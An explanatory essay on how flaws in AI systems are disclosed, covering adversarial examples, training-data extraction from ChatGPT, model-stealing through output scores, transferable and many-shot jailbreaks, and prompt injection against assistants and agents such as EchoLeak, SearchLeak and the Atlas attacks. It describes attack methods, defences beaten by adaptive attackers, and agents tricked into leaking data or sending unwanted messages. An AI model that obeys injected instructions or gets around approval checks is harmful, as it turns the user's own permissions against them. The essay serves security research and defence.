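CERT/CC issued a public notice about adversarial examples on 19 March 2020, when researchers had been publishing on them for more than six years. The notice, VU#425163, described a vulnerability in gradient descent and named no product. Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, and it repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. An attacker uses much the same calculation to adjust the input so that the error increases.

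CERT/CC warned that a system trained in this way "can always be fooled or manipulated if the adversary can interact with it." An attack could take from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. The note's examples included spectacle frames that made a face-recognition system identify the wrong person, and stickers on a closed test road that made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes.

CERT/CC knew of no practical solution. It recommended ordinary protective measures around the system and adversarial training, but warned that adversarial training did not guarantee safety. It also warned that two popular alternatives, cleaning up the input and hiding the gradient, fail against an attacker who knows about them. CERT/CC notified no vendors because the advice was generic, and it had nothing to embargo because the research was already public.

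Blaming gradient descent may have been too broad. Adversarial training also uses gradient descent, yet it produces networks that are more resistant to adversarial examples, and Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed the flaw to the networks' nearly linear behaviour. But the broad label was practical, because an organisation is more likely to know that it uses a neural network than how linear that network is.

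#### Whether the flaw should have a CVE number

VU#425163 did not have a CVE catalogue number. Later that year, three of the people who wrote it and a colleague asked what would happen if flaws in learning methods received such numbers (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*).

Much security work depends on CVE numbers. Scanning tools use them to list the known flaws in an organisation's software, and when US civilian agencies are told to patch all known vulnerabilities, they generally take that to mean those with a CVE number.

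Read literally, the CVE rules favoured giving the flaw a number. When there is no secure way to use a shared specification, the rules call for one number for the specification rather than one for every product. MD5, a cryptographic method with a known weakness, was a precedent. But a standards body had published MD5 and could answer for it, whereas gradient descent has no owner.

CERT/CC's own analysts disagreed. Several preferred to list the flaw as a general category of weakness, for three reasons:

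- Nobody owned the method and could take responsibility for repairing it.
- Some networks never receive input from an attacker, so using gradient descent does not by itself make a product exploitable.
- Many organisations require their staff to fix every flaw with a CVE number promptly, and this one had no fix.

When Spring and colleagues scored the flaw on the usual severity scale, assuming a reasonable worst case such as a car forced out of its lane, it received 10.0, the maximum. They suspected that the scale was unsuitable, because people use the same learning method in products with very different risks.

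Spring and colleagues also considered assigning vulnerability numbers to individual trained models. Their example was a T-shirt whose pattern hid the wearer from two well-known person-detection systems. Advice about a single model can be specific. A site could require staff to wear uniforms, or replace its cameras with infrared ones, which are harder to fool with printed fabric. But all trained models were vulnerable to an attacker who knew their defences, so every release would have an unresolved vulnerability number, and researchers might stop sharing their models.

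An earlier flaw in Apple's Face ID software, numbered CVE-2019-8760, may have been a case of this kind. Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models" but released no details, so it is unclear how closely the flaw resembled the others.

#### What a notice could still achieve

When there is no vendor or fix, a notice mainly helps the people who run the systems. Spring and colleagues expected some owners to discover that more of their systems were vulnerable than they had realised. They could then decide whether each system was worth the risk, or limit who could send it input. A shared number would also let them record which protections they had applied, and help any later fix reach them sooner.

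Finding the affected systems would be difficult, however. No list showed which products used which learning methods, and companies rarely disclosed this. Most scanning tools could not detect the flaw either, so staff would have to search by hand.

Researchers who studied attacks on machine learning usually published without warning anyone, which also conflicted with coordinated disclosure. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before submitting their paper, and all but one group replied and accepted the results. This was only a partial exception, because those designers were mostly other researchers, who could correct a claim but could not protect a company's customers.

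Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that existing disclosure practices could help with attacks on AI. CSET thought the practices would have to change, because when vendors could not secure their products, users would have to make more of the security decisions. It recommended that reports address users as well as vendors and emphasize mitigations more than patches.

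CSET also questioned how urgent the danger was, because attacks on machine learning often failed outside the laboratory, where lighting changes and a second sensor may catch the error. Spring and colleagues objected that much of the research assumed an attacker could make only tiny changes to an input. This assumption made the mathematics manageable and helped researchers understand networks, but it did not describe most attackers, since someone who can alter a file can usually alter as much of it as they like.

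### Whether the field has made progress

Research on the original problem continues with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical study of the type of network that KataGo uses. How to test defences also remains an open problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review that also presents testing software, found five incompatible approaches to evaluation in use. It reported that the research it reviewed contradicted the common assumptions that a fixed set of tests can establish safety and that average performance is a good guide to the worst case.

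*Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against large language models, is more pessimistic and warns that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress, because the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones. Researchers could agree on the correct label for an altered photograph and measure how much the picture had changed. They cannot easily make equivalent judgments about attacks on a language model, because it has no single task to secure.

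## Chatbot flaws reported to laboratories, 2023 and 2024

CERT/CC had no vendor to notify about gradient descent because nobody owned it, but a commercial chatbot has an owner. In 2023 and 2024, researchers reported several chatbot flaws to the companies before publishing, much as they would have done with ordinary software. In the two best-documented cases, they waited about 90 days, and the companies blocked or hindered the reported attack without removing its cause.

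### Training data extracted from ChatGPT

Language models memorise some passages of their training text word for word, which matters most when the text is private or original. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured how much memorised text an outsider could recover in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so the researchers assembled nine terabytes of public web text and searched it for whatever ChatGPT produced. They counted a passage only if it matched the text exactly for at least 50 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words). To see how long a match could be by chance, they compared a public training collection with news articles written after it was assembled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

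When the researchers first prompted ChatGPT with random scraps of text, only 0.02% of its output was memorised from its training data, compared with at least 0.85% for a related OpenAI model that was not built for conversation. They then found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word over and over could make it stop answering like a chatbot and start producing text that resembled web pages. They called this divergence. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data.

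Researchers spent $200 to extract more than 10,000 different passages from ChatGPT, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included paragraphs from novels, complete poems and contact details for dozens of people. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained personal information that ChatGPT had memorised.

The total amount that ChatGPT had memorised is much less certain. A statistical estimate gave at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences, but Nasr and colleagues thought this was far too low because they had so few samples. The widely repeated figure of about a gigabyte of text, or hundreds of millions of sequences, depends on the assumption that ChatGPT behaved like GPT-Neo 6B, a public model that they had studied at much greater length. However, their automatic search missed some copying. When they looked up 494 outputs by hand, they found 150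 on the web, but only 70 were in their own collection.

#### The report to OpenAI

Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on a different paper. The team realised on 31 July that the output was training data and sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August. They published on 28 November, 90 days after sending the draft, which is the period Project Zero allows for software bugs. They also sent drafts to the developers of the public models in the study.

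The 90 days were enough to block the one attack that had been reported. By publication, ChatGPT refused the original request when reporters tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*.

#### Blocking the request did not remove the memorised text

The team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a flaw that someone could attack, from an exploit, which is a particular way of attacking it. The exploit here was the request to repeat a word, which a developer could block by training the model to refuse such requests or by filtering them out. The vulnerabilities were that the model had memorised its training data and could diverge from its usual chatbot responses. Very different requests might exploit the same vulnerabilities.

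The post compares this to a website that builds database commands from whatever visitors type. An attacker can type text that the database treats as a command to delete records. A filter can reject that command, but the attacker can word it differently and get the same result. The proper repair is to rewrite the code so that the database never treats a visitor's text as a command. Web programmers know how to do that, but nobody had an equivalent repair for memorisation.

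An experiment in the paper provides the strongest evidence that memorised text remains in a model after its behaviour changes. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, entered each one without its last 50 tokens, and checked whether the model supplied the rest. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of the passages exactly, although it had produced them all before. The related model that was not built for conversation completed 75%.

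The two models had probably been fine-tuned differently, yet both had memorised the same passages. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised the passages during their original training and that fine-tuning had mostly hidden them. They did not repeat the experiment after OpenAI blocked the request. But a filter does not change the model's weights, and the experiment gives little reason to expect that a short round of refusal training would erase passages that earlier fine-tuning had not.

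Retraining might not have solved the problem either, even with duplicate text removed from the training data. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times, but Nasr and colleagues estimated about 6.76 million memorised sequences in both versions of the larger Pythia model they tested, one trained with duplicates and one without. They thought the method of removing duplicates had been too coarse, so a finer method might do better.

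The researchers also suspected that ChatGPT had memorised so much because OpenAI had trained it on the same text many times. Such repetition can make a smaller model as capable as a larger one, and the smaller model is cheaper to run. If they were right, reducing memorisation would have made the service more expensive to run.

The cause of the divergence was also unclear. During training, a special marker separates documents, and the model learns to disregard everything before the marker. Nasr and colleagues suspected that repeating a word many times had a similar effect, so that ChatGPT began a new document. They found some support for this explanation in the internal values of Meta's LLaMA 7B, but presented it as speculation.

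The case also showed that red teams can miss flaws if they test only the finished product. About 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week, but as far as the researchers could tell, nobody had noticed how readily it could reproduce training data. The best existing tests for memorisation would have missed it too, because fine-tuning hid the evidence. The post recommends also testing the model before fine-tuning, but outsiders could not do this because OpenAI had not released that version.

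#### Memorisation since 2025

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues reported that their attack on ChatGPT worked on no other commercial model they had tried. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) cites their later figures for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts. But only 0.35% of the tokens it then produced were copied from training data, so the attack was too expensive to be practical. The peer-reviewed version of the original study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), still stresses the limits of existing safeguards against such leaks.

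*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* describes a way to get requests past the filters that screen them. With this method, the old repetition attack made Gemini 2.5 Flash diverge from repeating a word. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word, which suggests that it may no longer tend to diverge, although one small test cannot establish that. The researchers did not try to extract training data, so their result shows only that one newer model could still diverge.

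### How output scores reveal a model's size

The second case concerned company secrets rather than training data. OpenAI and Google did not publish the size of their leading models, partly for competitive reasons. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers could work out one important dimension of a model, and copy its last layer, by sending ordinary queries.

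A language model chooses its next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. The earlier layers summarise the prompt as a list of hidden numbers, and the last layer multiplies these by fixed weights to calculate the scores. The length of the list, called the model's hidden width, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. The LLaMA models, for example, have widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

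Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and a hidden width of two. For each prompt, the earlier layers produce two hidden numbers, a and b. The score for "fish" is a + b, and the score for "bird" is 2a − b. The attacker sees only the scores in the last three columns.

| Word | Weights on a and b | Prompt 1 (a = 3, b = 1) | Prompt 2 (a = 1, b = 2) | Prompt 3 (a = 5, b = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
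| cat | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| fish | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| bird | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| horse | 1, −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

For each of the five words, the score for prompt 3 equals the score for prompt 1 plus twice the score for prompt 2. A fourth prompt's column would also be a combination of the first two, because any pair of hidden numbers is a combination of (3, 1) and (1, 2). With a hidden width of three, the third column would normally not have been a combination of the first two.

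The number of columns that are not combinations of the others is the rank of the table. In matrix form, with n prompts:

```
Q = W × H
(5 × n) = (5 × 2) × (2 × n)
rank(Q) ≤ 2
```

Q contains the scores, W the weights and H the hidden numbers. For a model of width h, the rank of Q cannot exceed h. It equals h if W has rank h and the prompts are varied enough for H to have rank h too. An attacker can therefore add prompts until the rank of Q stops rising, and the final rank is the width.

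Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues instead calculated how much each additional dimension contributed to the scores and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. Their estimates were exact or off by one for five of the six public models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, because the model used only 757 dimensions at its normal numerical precision.

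The same table also reveals the weights in the last layer, though not uniquely. Doubling every weight in the example and halving every hidden number would leave the scores unchanged. Carlini and colleagues therefore recovered the layer only up to a transformation of this general kind. They proved that nobody can recover the exact weights from the scores alone, although a closer reconstruction than theirs is possible in principle.

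#### Costs and disclosure

No commercial service displayed all the scores. OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and a separate setting, called logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Customers who used both functions together could bring other tokens into the top five and work out the missing scores. OpenAI gave the researchers permission to test five of its models:

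| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finding the width took fewer than 2 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for each GPT-3.5 model. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths. They agreed and deleted the data from the attack. They published the other three widths because OpenAI had already retired those models.

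A blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. The researchers thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial interfaces. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. After 90 days Google changed its interface. OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the researchers published later that month.

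#### A fix that restricted a function

Every defence that Carlini and colleagues considered had a drawback. Removing logit bias would have stopped the attack, but customers used it for legitimate purposes, such as keeping a model's output to a permitted format. A list of forbidden tokens would have preserved only some of those uses. Adding random noise to the scores could have made the model less useful. Limiting the number of queries would have required the company to track what all its customers asked, which raised privacy concerns.

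Developers could also have changed the model itself. Adding the right kind of layer would have removed the mathematical weakness, but that layer would have been very large and inefficient. They could instead have added false dimensions that hardly affected the answers. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small so that an attacker would wrongly conclude its width was 1,024.

Google and OpenAI restricted the use of logit bias and output probabilities together, but customers could still use each one separately. After OpenAI's change, logit bias no longer affected the probabilities that customers saw.

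After the change, an attacker who saw no probabilities could still work out the scores by adjusting the bias repeatedly and watching which token the model chose. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times the 0.25 needed before. The cause of the flaw, the limited rank of the model's last layer, remained. Anthropic's models were never vulnerable to the attack because its interface had never offered logit bias.

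It is doubtful that the attack could do much harm. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, and they had no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers, where the calculations are no longer simple multiplication. They were more concerned that later attacks might recover more of the model.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues later reported a smaller leak in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. They showed that 20 output probabilities from one query are enough to identify the number format a model uses for its calculations, and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a less precise format than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Displaying probabilities can therefore still reveal internal details, although this method does not reveal a model's width.

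### Notice to other laboratories

The extraction attack on ChatGPT mainly affected OpenAI. Jailbreaks often affect several developers, so researchers who find one have to decide which companies to warn.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automatic search on small public models for strings of text that could get past refusal training. The same strings worked on commercial chatbots that the researchers had no inside access to, with success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude. The researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing the paper and their code.

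Those companies could block the particular strings in the paper, but the search could produce more. Zou and colleagues pointed out that developers of image-recognition systems rarely used even the best defences against adversarial examples, because they were costly and gave limited protection. They suggested that developers consider entirely different approaches instead of trying to repair a finished model.

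The 2026 PatchBench results suggest that jailbreaks transfer unevenly between models, so a developer that hears of a jailbreak in a competitor's model still has to test its own model.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* reported a weakness in the company's own models and those of other developers. A model became more likely to comply with a harmful request if the prompt also contained many invented examples of an assistant complying with such requests. Anthropic told other AI companies and academic researchers about the technique in confidence before publishing the paper on 2 April 2024.

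Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing. The problem was hard to fix, and more researchers working on it might find a solution sooner. The company wanted AI developers to make a habit of sharing such discoveries. The technique was simple enough that others would probably find it soon. And models could not yet cause catastrophic harm, so it was better to work on jailbreaks before more dangerous models arrived.

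When Anthropic published the attack, it had a mitigation but no complete fix. Fine-tuning the model to refuse these prompts only increased the number of examples an attacker needed. Screening and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, in one case reducing the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Limiting prompt length would have prevented the attack entirely, but customers wanted to give the model long documents. The attack also seemed to depend on the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples in a prompt, since performance on harmless tasks improved with more examples in the same statistical pattern. A developer could therefore hardly remove the cause without damaging an ability that users relied on.

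Carlini and colleagues also argued that attackers might discover a simple flaw whether or not anyone published it. They had good evidence for this, since another group had independently found the weakness in output scores at about the same time. The ChatGPT case partly supports the argument, because several people noticed the strange effect of repetition in August 2023, before OpenAI received its report, but did not realise that the output was training data. Anthropic could only predict that others would discover many-shot jailbreaking, though other researchers had already studied versions with shorter prompts.

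Nasr and colleagues published for a different reason, to warn people building products. They advised against using language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards. This advice was still useful after OpenAI blocked the original request, because anyone who trained a model on private records could face the same problem. A confidential report to OpenAI would not have reached those developers.

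Much of this cooperation depended on a small group of people. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, who worked at Google DeepMind, co-wrote the extraction study, the model-stealing study and the paper by Zou and colleagues. Another co-author of the model-stealing study worked at OpenAI. Such researchers probably had little trouble finding the right person to contact at another company. Outsiders have fewer options, since OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

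## Prompt injection in assistants and agents, 2022 to 2026

The researchers who reported chatbot flaws in 2023 and 2024 typed the prompts themselves. Meanwhile, companies were connecting language models to email, files and the web, so text written by strangers began to reach the models too. Through that text, a stranger can attack a system by prompt injection without having an account on it, and the victim is usually a user of that system. The possible harm is greater with an agent, a model that can also act through other software, such as by sending messages or moving money.

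### How a stranger's text gains authority

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The assistant's software prepares the model's input in four steps:

1. It starts with the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. These might tell the model to summarise messages and never to forward them.
2. It adds the employee's request.
3. It fetches the messages, including any from strangers, and adds their text.
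4. It converts all of this into one sequence of tokens.

The model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again:

```
input = system prompt + user's request + fetched text
next token: chosen from P(token | all tokens so far)
```

Nothing in this calculation restricts the model to following instructions from the first two parts. A sentence worded as an instruction in a stranger's message affects the next token through the same weights as the developer's own instructions.

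Developers put markers between the parts of a model's input and train the model to give the system prompt priority. But the model processes the markers as tokens too, and its tendency to prioritise the system prompt is learned, so the right wording can overcome it. When Nasr and colleagues attacked defences that relied on such training, most of their attempts worked by imitating system-level instructions.

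Prompt injection is a design flaw, since the software does what its developers built it to do. The model cannot ignore every instruction in fetched text, because users sometimes want it to act on one, such as a colleague's request to move a meeting.

### Why the cure for SQL injection has no equivalent

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained the difficulty by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types text that its database treats as a command. In December 2025, the agency's technical director for platforms research, David C, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security professionals assumed the two attacks were alike and that this could undermine their defences.

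SQL injection has a cure, the parameterised query. The developer writes the command with a placeholder where the visitor's text will go:

```
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = ?
```

The program sends the visitor's text separately from the command, whose structure is already fixed, so the database only searches for a member of staff whose name matches that text. If the visitor types a command instead of a name, the database still treats it as a name and finds no match.

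A language model has no such placeholder. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve the application. A database can look up a name without interpreting it, but the model has to interpret the CV to score it, using the same calculation it applies to the recruiter's request.

Researchers have tried to make models distinguish instructions from data by detecting injections, training models to prioritize instructions over data, and marking which text is data. David C expects these methods to make attacks harder but not to solve the problem, because the underlying technology still does not distinguish instructions from data.

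The post instead recommends treating the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program with extensive permissions that can be tricked into using them for someone who has fewer. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore assume that anyone who can get text to the model can use every tool the model can use. The post advises limiting those tools with ordinary software, and cites designs published earlier in 2025 that do this.

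David C also recommends logging what the model reads, writes and does, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may be visible. The post warns against relying on lists of blocked phrases, and against any product whose maker claims it stops prompt injection. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

Some press coverage made stronger claims than the post. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection* describes the problem as impossible to eliminate entirely. David C wrote about "current" models and considered it "very possible" that the problem would never be fully mitigated. CyberScoop also attributed the mixing of trusted and untrusted text to the models, whereas David C attributed it to developers. This difference matters because a developer who cannot change the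 model can still decide what goes into its prompt.

### From a new name to an acknowledged limit

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. David C links to a 12 September 2022 post by the programmer Simon Willison and to an article in which the company Preamble called prompt injection a critical vulnerability in OpenAI's GPT-3. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), other researchers that year distinguished two main types, in which the attacker either replaces the model's task with another or gets the model to reveal its hidden instructions.

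Greshake and colleagues' *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) showed that an attacker could inject a prompt without using the system, by placing instructions in material that a model would later read. The researchers called this indirect prompt injection. In one test on a search application built on GPT-4, an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article was the first stage of the attack, and a search result supplied the second. Another injection succeeded even though the researchers had encoded it, so a filter looking for suspicious words would have missed it.

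Greshake and colleagues also hid an instruction in a picture. The attack resembled the adversarial examples of the previous decade, but it passed the instruction to the part of the model that processes language instead of disrupting the part that recognises images.

Two weeks after the NCSC's post, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and judged it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. Because the agent may read emails, shared documents, forum posts and any page on the web, OpenAI described the number of places where an attacker could leave instructions as effectively unlimited. Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) reported that OpenAI's statement raised doubts about whether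 agents could ever work safely on the open web.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, reached a similar conclusion about the cause in June 2026. As Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* summarises it, models receive commands and data as a single stream of tokens, with no reliable way to mark which is which. OWASP's report, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, links prompt injection to six of the organisation's ten categories of risk for agents. It cites catalogued vulnerabilities, vendors' warnings or reports of breaches for nearly every category, whereas the 2025 edition mostly described plausible threats.

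Much of the new evidence came from programming assistants, which made up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracked. CyberScoop describes assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic that developers had built into automated work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The assistants read descriptions of proposed changes, which outsiders can sometimes write, and could treat instructions in those descriptions as legitimate. Some assistants needed a person's approval for major actions, but researchers found a way around this requirement.

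### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The strongest evidence against the available defences comes from a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who got past all twelve published defences they tested. They tested ten against prompt injection and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. The team included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the twelve, Model Armor, was a Google product.

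Most of the defences had looked nearly perfect in earlier tests. The designers of MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, had reported that only 2% of attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues themselves measured rates as low as 1% for two others, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, when they used the fixed attacks that came with a standard test called AgentDojo. They then used four kinds of tester that could adapt to each defence:

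- A gradient search looked for tokens that made the desired answer more likely, much as earlier researchers had altered pixels. It was less reliable on text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker, itself a language model, proposed an attack, saw the response and a score, and tried again, with five attempts in each session. Further training then favoured whatever had scored well.
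- A search program asked a language model for variations on earlier attempts, eight at a time. A second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the program built on promising ones.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They faced 40 challenges and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded.

The highest success rates that the automated testers achieved were:

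| Defence | How it works | Most successful automated tester | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text | Search | Over 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the fetched text | Search | Over 95 |
| RPO | Adds protective wording to the prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
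| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Search | Over 90 |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | Search | 71 |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret | Reinforcement learning | Over 80 |
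| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 95 |

The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's, and it was about as high as with no defence. The MELON figure comes from an attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked. Without that knowledge, the same program succeeded 76% of the time, so keeping the defence's design secret would have helped only a little.

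The classifiers failed partly because successful injections often looked like ordinary office messages. One presented a harmful action as a step that company policy required. A classifier strict enough to catch such text would also block many genuine messages. Adding more classifiers did not solve the problem, though Nasr and colleagues still recommend them as a way to stop unsophisticated attacks that takes little compute.

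People did better than the programs. On a selection of the challenges, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors solved them all. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because a challenge counted as solved if any of several hundred competitors solved it. But they often had less information than the programs, and nobody told them which defence was in place. Nasr and colleagues also cite earlier contests, including a large public competition on AI agents in 2025, where skilled people outperformed automated attacks.

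The percentages apply to a determined attacker with plenty of computing power, because the researchers tested whether the defences could be beaten, not how much effort that took. The attacker could also try repeatedly and see each classifier's confidence score. A criminal who sends one email to a stranger's assistant gets much less feedback. The researchers also warn against using these figures to rank the defences, since they did not test every defence the same way.

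### Whether newer systems resist better

Agents have become harder to attack by some measures. The International AI Safety Report found in 2025 that success rates for prompt injection were falling but still substantial. OpenAI also reported progress in defending Atlas and described its method in some detail.

OpenAI trained a language model to attack its browser agent. The attacker sends a proposed injection to a simulator, which returns the reasoning and actions the agent would produce. The attacker revises the injection several times before finalizing it, and training rewards the versions that work. OpenAI expects its attacker to find weaknesses before outsiders do, because outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning.

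Some of the attacks took the agent through dozens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and released it to all Atlas users.

This method has a better record than training against a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training gave real resistance only when developers kept searching for new attacks as the network learned, and only against the kinds of attack they searched for. OpenAI's attacker may likewise miss strategies that an outsider would try. OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The company still advises people to keep the agent logged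 out of websites when a task allows, check its requests for confirmation and give it narrow tasks.

In August 2026, OWASP ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to language-model applications for the third time, but it would have missed the top ten in a ranking based only on recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says few successful attacks reach public records because security teams work hard to prevent them.

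That is plausible, but the number of incidents would also be low if practitioners overestimate the threat, so incident counts alone cannot settle the matter. Either way, OWASP advises developers to assume that an injection will eventually succeed and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

### Leaks from Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and meetings. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that a single email from outside an organisation could make Copilot leak internal information. The recipient did not have to click on anything. The leak happened when they later asked Copilot a question and Copilot read the email while preparing an answer. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak.

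Microsoft already had several safeguards. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but the email read like an ordinary business request. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some kinds of link. The browser blocked requests to unapproved sites but allowed requests to a Microsoft service that could pass information on to the attacker.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June, about five months after the report. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral credit coordinated disclosure with preventing harm.

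Microsoft closed the route that Aim Labs had found. It began removing certain links and images from incoming material, and reportedly let organisations keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Keeping them away is more thorough but makes Copilot less useful, since an answer may depend on something a customer wrote.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) warned on behalf of Aim Labs that other assistants might have the same weakness. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that make such data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send information out.

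Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another way to make Copilot leak data, this time through the search function of its business version. One click on a link to Microsoft's own site could expose emails, security codes and company files. The link contained text that was supposed to be a search query, but Copilot followed it as an instruction. A safeguard against dangerous output took effect slightly too late, and the information again left through an approved Microsoft service.

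Varonis, a data-security company, had already found a similar attack on the personal version of Copilot, called Reprompt. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* connects all three:

| | EchoLeak | Reprompt | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of Copilot | Microsoft 365 | Personal | Microsoft 365 Enterprise Search |
| Source of the attacker's text | An email | A link | A link |
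| What the victim did | Used Copilot as normal | Clicked once | Clicked once |
| When Microsoft fixed it | May 2025 | January 2026 | By June 2026 |

Two of SearchLeak's three components were familiar kinds of web bug that developers know how to patch. The first component might also have had a simple remedy, such as asking the user to confirm any query that arrives in a link. Developers can therefore repair some parts of a prompt-injection attack. But in all three leaks Copilot acted on an attacker's words with the victim's permissions, and repairing a link filter or a list of approved sites does not change that.

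The two Microsoft 365 flaws, EchoLeak and SearchLeak, received separate CVE numbers (CVE-2025-32711 and CVE-2026-42824). An organisation tracking these numbers would correctly record both flaws as fixed, though prompt injection against Copilot remained possible. The severity scores may also mislead. SearchLeak scored 6.5 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak, mainly because it needed a click, but Microsoft still rated it critical.

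### When vendors call the behaviour intended

Microsoft accepted these reports as vulnerabilities. Google also fixed a flaw in its Gemini assistant after a private report, according to The Hacker News. The security company Miggo had found that text in a calendar invitation could make Gemini copy a user's private meetings into a new event, which the attacker could often read.

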